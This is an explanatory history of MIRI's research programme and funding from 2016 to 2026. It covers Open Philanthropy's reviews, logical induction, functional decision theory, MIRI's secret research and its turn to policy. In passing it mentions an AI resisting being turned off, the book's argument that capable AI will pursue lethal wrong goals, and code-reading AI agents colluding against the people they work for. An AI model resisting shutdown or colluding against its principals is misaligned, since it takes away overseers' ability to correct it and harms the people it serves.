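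MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that reviewers with limited time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, an unimpressed review is very weak evidence about whether it had. For example, a donor might think there is a 50% chance that *Asymptotic Convergence* is real progress. If a reviewer has an 8% chance of praising the paper if it is real progress and no chance if it is not, the probability of a lukewarm review is 92% if it is and 100% if it is not. Such a review would lower the donor's estimate to 0.92 / 1.92, or about 48%, and a second, independent one would lower it only to 46%. Reviewers sometimes praise worthless papers, and allowing for that would make the drop even smaller.

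Evidence would change the donor's mind only if it were much more likely in one case than in the other. Suppose a judge with plenty of time and background would be convinced 70% of the time if there were real progress and 20% of the time if there were not. If that judge remains unconvinced, the donor's belief in real progress drops from 50% to about 27%. These figures are only illustrative, but Dewey was close to such a judge. He had worked with MIRI before and had done research on AI safety at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Soares later said that he was not surprised by most of the advisers' doubts but was surprised by the size of the gap with Dewey. Soares also did not expect the errors in the proof, so they are more informative than the lack of enthusiasm, but they are evidence about MIRI's care more than about the value of its ideas. In MIRI's favor, it said that the two weaker papers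 had led directly to logical induction, a result that experts could check once it was written up.

### The dispute over fairness

Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have co-written. As a result, the five items were not the ones most likely to impress an academic. These criteria were sensible for deciding whether to pay for new hires, but they make the comparison with a graduate student a poor measure of MIRI's whole output.

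MIRI had also submitted a paper on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory, which Open Philanthropy left out because it did not meet its other criteria. Players who learn about each other must assign some probability to the strategy the other is actually using, which is hard to guarantee when each is reasoning about the other. MIRI's solution appeared in 2016 at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a well-regarded conference. Soares gave it a more than 40% chance of a good outside verdict, far higher than for any paper Open Philanthropy reviewed. He had also counted *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as a single result. He said neither was compelling alone, and the interesting discovery was that the simple methods for respecting logic and for learning patterns did not fit together. Reviewers who received only one of the papers would have had difficulty seeing this.

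Yudkowsky had written down a more general objection before the reviews. He thought that progress in AI safety mostly consisted of conceptual clarity, meaning seeing a problem precisely enough to know that it is open. For example, it is easier to joke that an AI might resist being turned off than to state what would make it indifferent to the off switch. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for achieving this indifference failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as progress because its readers would no longer assume that the problem was easy. He expected the ideas that eventually mattered to have simple cores that would make a reviewer think, "Oh I could have thought of that," and he took difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused.

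Yudkowsky has a point, since a good definition can look obvious once somebody has found it. But shallow ideas look obvious too, and his account gives a donor no way to tell the two apart. It also implies that the praise for Fallenstein and Kumar's difficult paper should count for little.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford who donated to MIRI that year, made a similar case on the Effective Altruism Forum. He called the comparison with an unsupervised student "bemusingly unfair", because stating a new problem well can be most of the work. He thought it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of some of Oxford's most talented doctoral students in mathematics. Steinhardt, one of the reviewers, replied that the reviewers had cared about this too, and quoted academics who had asked whether MIRI's definitions suited the problems it wanted to solve. Cotton-Barratt admitted that he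 had not quite done his homework. He concluded that the remaining disagreement was over whether to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt. He was inclined to assume that MIRI's work had value when MIRI could not explain that value clearly, and Open Philanthropy was not.

Gregory Lewis, who had first complained about MIRI's lack of tangible results more than four years earlier, took the opposite view in another discussion on the Forum. He agreed that the comparison with a student was harsh, given how the papers had been selected, but he could hardly imagine a fairer review. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI, Dewey had spent 100 hours on the review, and outside experts had read the papers. If they all still failed to see the value of the research, Lewis thought the most likely explanation was that it was not very good or not aimed at the right problem. He thought that blaming their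 lack of understanding made MIRI sound like "a mystical tradition". He also bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable, and lost when Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017.

Soares answered Lewis by taking much of the blame. He said he had let Dewey's questions centre on which specific failures of an AI system the research would prevent, and had tried to answer them instead of explaining that MIRI did not choose its problems that way. When Dewey wrote up his understanding halfway through, Soares found that Dewey had taken many of the ideas to mean something quite different from what he had intended. He said he should have asked Dewey to explain the ideas back to him much earlier. This makes Dewey's scepticism weaker evidence against the research than it first appears. But Soares also admitted that several of the concepts had not been clear enough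 in his own head, which was a more serious problem than a badly run conversation because the programme's main product was supposed to be conceptual clarity.

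## MIRI's research record from 2017 to 2026

The 2016 reviewers disliked two papers that MIRI regarded as steps towards logical induction, a bigger result that it released the same year. In 2017, that result helped MIRI get a grant more than seven times as large as the first.

### Beliefs as prices

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a statement a 50% chance is therefore offering to buy or sell shares in it for 50 cents. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven statements day by day, and the reasoner has to set sensible prices before the proofs arrive.

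A trader is a program that reads each day's prices and decides what to buy and sell. The value of its holdings depends on how the unsettled statements turn out, and any outcome that doesn't contradict what the theorem prover has established counts as possible. The trader exploits the reasoner if its possible gains grow without limit over time while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days.

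Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing "this digit of pi is a 7" at 15 cents, for digits too distant to calculate. If 7s keep turning up about one time in ten, a trader that sells one $1 share per digit takes in 15 cents and pays out 10 cents on average. After a thousand digits it is about $50 ahead, and it can limit its risk by staking a little of its money at a time. The trader's profit can grow without limit, so the reasoner is not a logical inductor. A logical inductor's price has to settle near 10 cents unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. For a similar reason, no price can swing forever, because a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

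Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard. Their algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one firm, limits what each can lose, and sets each day's prices so that the firm can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. Such prices always exist because a trader's orders must change continuously with the price.

In 2016 one academic complained that *Inductive Coherence* gave no reason to prefer its particular requirements. *Logical Induction* answers this complaint well. It collects twelve properties that its authors and earlier researchers had wanted from a good reasoner, and shows that ten of them follow from the other two, which are that a computer can calculate the prices and that no efficient trader can exploit them. But the complaint about practicality still applies. The guarantees concern the long run, the limits on how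 long that is are poor, and the paper calls its own account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

The full paper is a preprint. A peer-reviewed conference, Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, published a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017). The shorter version omits the proofs and refers readers to the preprint, so its acceptance does not show that a referee checked the proofs. MIRI said in 2016 that it was submitting the full paper to journals, but a critic who looked in 2018 found no journal version.

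### Dewey's doubts

Daniel Dewey, who took part in the 2016 review, explained his own doubts in 2017. As he understood MIRI's case, people may be unable to correct a very capable AI once it is running. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how it should reason will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic. MIRI therefore wanted to understand the basic principles first.

Dewey agreed that the existing theories were inadequate. But he gave only about a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's research would significantly help people build safe AI, even if hardly anyone did other kinds of safety research. He doubted that early advanced systems would fit the research's formal descriptions. The closest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, and he did not know of anyone using such a description to predict or fix a fault in a real system.

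He also thought that more AI researchers would have supported the work if it were promising. MIRI's unusual style and its position outside the universities might explain some of the lack of support, but academics had taken up other problems that MIRI raised, such as how to build an AI that lets people correct it.

His estimate fell to about 10% when he considered the alternatives. Drawing on Paul Christiano's writing, he favoured training an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Even a rough model of human values would be enough for such a system to ask its user when in doubt and to avoid killing anybody.

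Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He said the work of Claude Shannon and Alan Turing was a better example of useful basic theory. He compared the mistakes he feared to a small decision in the design of the programming language C. The way C marks the end of a piece of text, chosen in the early 1970s, still causes security flaws.

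Dewey's first doubt has held up well. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) writes that even the engineers who design current AI often cannot understand how it thinks, except by reading the text it produces while reasoning. MIRI's theories do not usefully describe such systems. But MIRI had also warned about this opacity, which leaves open whether training on human approval will be enough.

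The argument from AI researchers' silence was weaker, as Dewey partly admitted. He believed that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up, mainly because a few who had studied it closely told him it was good. He knew of no AI researcher who had similarly vouched for the rest of MIRI's work, but Open Philanthropy found one a few months later.

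### A grant and a secret review

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The grant was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget, which implies a budget of around $2.5 million a year. The main reason for it was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

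Open Philanthropy remained sceptical on balance after consulting its technical advisers, and concluded only that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One expert's favourable review can support a claim that modest, especially when the absence of such an expert had been part of the case against MIRI. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people Open Philanthropy had approached. If ten experts each independently had a 10% chance of liking worthless work, the chance that at least one would like it is about 65%.

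Because of the grant, Gregory Lewis also lost a $1,000 bet he had made at even odds with Carl Shulman, who had once worked at MIRI. Shulman chose MIRI as the charity to receive the money. Lewis said that MIRI must be doing better than he had thought.

In 2018 a philosopher of science objected on the Effective Altruism Forum to Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI. The grant was more than twice as large as a typical European Research Council grant for early-career scientists, which is about €1.5 million. Open Philanthropy had explained it in a few paragraphs, though it had written at length about its earlier $500,000 grant. When the philosopher asked for its criteria, Open Philanthropy answered that it had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning and did not have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name. The philosopher wanted a panel of experts to evaluate applicants instead,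 with some weight given to their publications.

The objection understated MIRI's record. Lewis, himself a critic, pointed to two papers at the Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence conference and the short version of the logical induction paper. Other commenters said that reviewers are usually anonymous and that a private funder may spend its money as it likes. But the philosopher objected to withholding the report, not to anonymity, and this is a stronger point than the defenders acknowledged. Open Philanthropy had published anonymous reviews in 2016, which let Soares answer them and his colleagues repair a proof, whereas outsiders could not check the review behind a much larger grant.

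### What referees made of MIRI's decision theory

Philosophers, meanwhile, were reviewing MIRI's work on decision theory for philosophy journals. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Suppose the police separately question a prisoner and her exact clone. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Under the standard causal theory, each should confess because her choice cannot affect what the other does. Under functional decision theory, the prisoner should stay silent because her clone is running the same procedure and will make the same choice.

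In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published an edited version of his referee report on MIRI's paper on functional decision theory. He had recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round of major revisions, so the editors rejected it. Schwarz thought the theory was wrong. For example, it tells a person to refuse a blackmailer who wants $1 to keep a ruinous secret, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz objected that this doesn't help someone who is already being blackmailed. He said his disagreement with the theory was not why he had advised against accepting the paper as it stood, since he rarely agreed with the papers he read. He thought it made a significant point but did not make it clearly, place it properly in the literature or support it with coherent arguments.

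His most serious technical complaint was that the theory requires reasoning from impossible suppositions. If the prisoner's procedure outputs "stay silent", then asking what would happen if it output "confess" means supposing something mathematically false, like supposing that 7 is even. In ordinary mathematics, everything follows from a falsehood, so the prisoner could derive both that confessing would free her and that it would jail her for life. The theory therefore needs a rule for which conclusions to draw, and Yudkowsky and Soares had acknowledged that they did not have one.

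Schwarz also found that they had overlooked similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. He disputed their claim that their agents "outperform" others, because an agent known for refusing blackmail will face it less often but will do worse than a rival once it happens. Which agent does better therefore depends on how one measures performance.

He denied that the editors had rejected the paper because its authors were outsiders, and noted that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. The publication of a related paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, supports him. Soares wrote it with Ben Levinstein, an academic decision theorist, and MIRI announced it in March 2017 in *New paper* (2017). MIRI reported in its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted it, and the journal published it in May 2020 (Levinstein and Soares 2020).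 In the 2017 abstract, they claimed that both leading decision theories face "fatal counterexamples". The published abstract omits "fatal", perhaps because a referee objected.

The journal's acceptance shows that MIRI's ideas could pass demanding peer review, at least with a co-author who knew the field. However, the philosopher William MacAskill observed in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that academic decision theorists do not take the theory very seriously, though many people in the rationalist community around Less Wrong do.

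### Research behind closed doors

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train modern neural networks. It wanted a method that people could understand and direct from the start, and it was hiring engineers to test ideas in software. Soares gave almost no technical details about this research.

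He argued that MIRI was in a hurry and that writing for outsiders took time. He compared its unfinished ideas to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced their contents to a few equations. He also feared that some insights might speed up dangerous AI, and thought it was hard to predict which ones. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors, does not make computers faster and would be safe to share. Probability theory looked just as harmless but later became central to machine learning. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they held back from ideas they had not yet checked for such dangers, and that they thought more freely in closed sessions.

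Soares also said that academic publishing was a poor fit for the work. He knew of no AI journal or conference that would welcome a paper whose main result was that its authors were less confused than before. He apologised for explaining this poorly in his own academic papers.

Soares's worry about danger is hard to reconcile with his remark that machine learning researchers had no practical use for MIRI's theories, unless an idea becomes useful only many years later. In that case, secrecy guards against a distant and uncertain harm, but its drawbacks begin at once. Soares called these drawbacks substantial. He said MIRI would get less feedback from other scientists and find it harder to recruit, and donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director,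 said the experiment was useful partly because others could learn from its consequences.

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new research to end soon. A year later MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. Its research staff was then about to reach 20. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, more than four times what it spent in 2015, and Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million that year. In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

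Donors could have checked very little of this. They could see MIRI's spending and staff numbers and read what it released. In 2020 this included Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world, and a paper by Kosoy and Alex Appel in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. But MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole. Donors had to rely on MIRI's own account of the main programme, which changed from steady progress to failure within twelve months.

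MIRI deserves credit for reporting the failure plainly and for not holding a formal fundraiser that winter while it had no settled plan. But because it had published no technical account, other researchers could not tell which of Soares's three explanations was right or avoid repeating the same mistakes. A large funder can have an expert review private results in confidence, as Open Philanthropy did with logical induction in 2016. Small donors must then trust the funder, as readers of the 2017 grant announcement had to.

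### The turn to policy

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan but did not find a technical one. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now thought it very unlikely that anyone would learn to make smarter-than-human AI safe in time, and said that the whole field, "including at MIRI", had made little of the progress needed. But the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss extinction, so an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development seemed slightly more achievable. MIRI later described its objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

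One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was still MIRI's greater advantage over the medium to long term, and wanted technical work on questions such as safety standards, aimed at regulators, government scientists and AI companies. MIRI set up a Technical Governance Team for this general kind of research. It also continued some research on AI safety itself, though "much less than before", according to a member of its communications team on the Forum.

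MIRI's best-known product since then is Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) is a separate, shorter statement of MIRI's position. It argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that very capable systems will pursue goals, and that these will very probably be the wrong goals, with lethal results. It concludes that only aggressive government action can prevent this.

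Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk*, found it more accessible but much less coherent than the authors' earlier writing. Yudkowsky had formed his views when he expected programmers to write advanced AI by hand. Modern AI instead learns from enormous amounts of human writing, which Collier thought might give it human values and ways of thinking. Yet the authors' conclusions had not changed. A MIRI employee replied on the Forum that the argument never depended on how anyone built the AI, and that learned systems are even harder to make safe than hand-written ones because nobody designs their inner workings. The employee also accused Collier of getting basic facts about the book wrong.

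The reply explains why Yudkowsky could be wrong about the technology and still keep his general worry, but another commenter noticed that it defended a weaker claim than the book's. An AI could be very hard to make safe without being almost certain to kill everyone. To get from the first claim to the second, the authors need to show how real systems acquire their goals. The change of technology that Collier described matters a great deal to that question.

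MIRI's finances are now a little easier to follow than its choice of projects. At the end of 2024 it had reserves for about two years, according to an automatic summary of its annual update. In late 2025 a Forum user asked for a list of its recent outputs and their costs. The same employee replied that MIRI publishes some of this information but wants the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one. The employee added that donors who want to pay for a specific, known product should give MIRI less. The employee's personal view was that the early mathematical research and the book were clear successes, and that an ambitious research push around 2020 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

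In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions Over Fears AI Could Wipe Out* reported that Soares, by then MIRI's president, thought AI could cause human extinction within a decade and wanted limits on its development. Politicians had begun to propose such limits, and Levine mentions a bill to ban superintelligence in the British House of Commons and another announced in the US Congress. Donors can follow the bills' progress but would struggle to say how much is due to MIRI, since many other scientists and public figures have called for the same thing.

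### Later uses of the early mathematics

MIRI's mathematics from before 2017 still has a small academic readership. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty and examines whether the market in logical induction could help price other claims that nobody can settle. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), published at the same conference as the short version of the logical induction paper, addresses the related problem of how an agent with limited computing power should choose its actions.

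Levine gives the work its most favourable recent assessment, in a survey meant to recruit mathematicians to AI safety. The survey presents logical induction as a precise way for one AI agent to estimate what another will do, and gives even more space to the result on cooperating programs that MIRI took to a workshop in 2014. In that result, a program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, which says that when a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If a proof of it exists, each FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, and the logical system they use can verify this fact about them. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate, so they do.

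Levine thinks AI agents that can read each other's code might one day cooperate in this way, or collude against the people they work for. But neither Levine nor MIRI points to a working AI system that logical induction or FairBot has made safer.

Levine reports that other researchers have at least checked some of the mathematics by putting proofs of this type of cooperation into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The practical version is less settled. FairBot may search forever, so Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, proved a form of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced the paper containing this proof about a year late. One of Levine's open problems is to establish a condition that Critch's theorem needs and then use a "repaired" argument to calculate how long the proofs must be before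 two FairBots cooperate.
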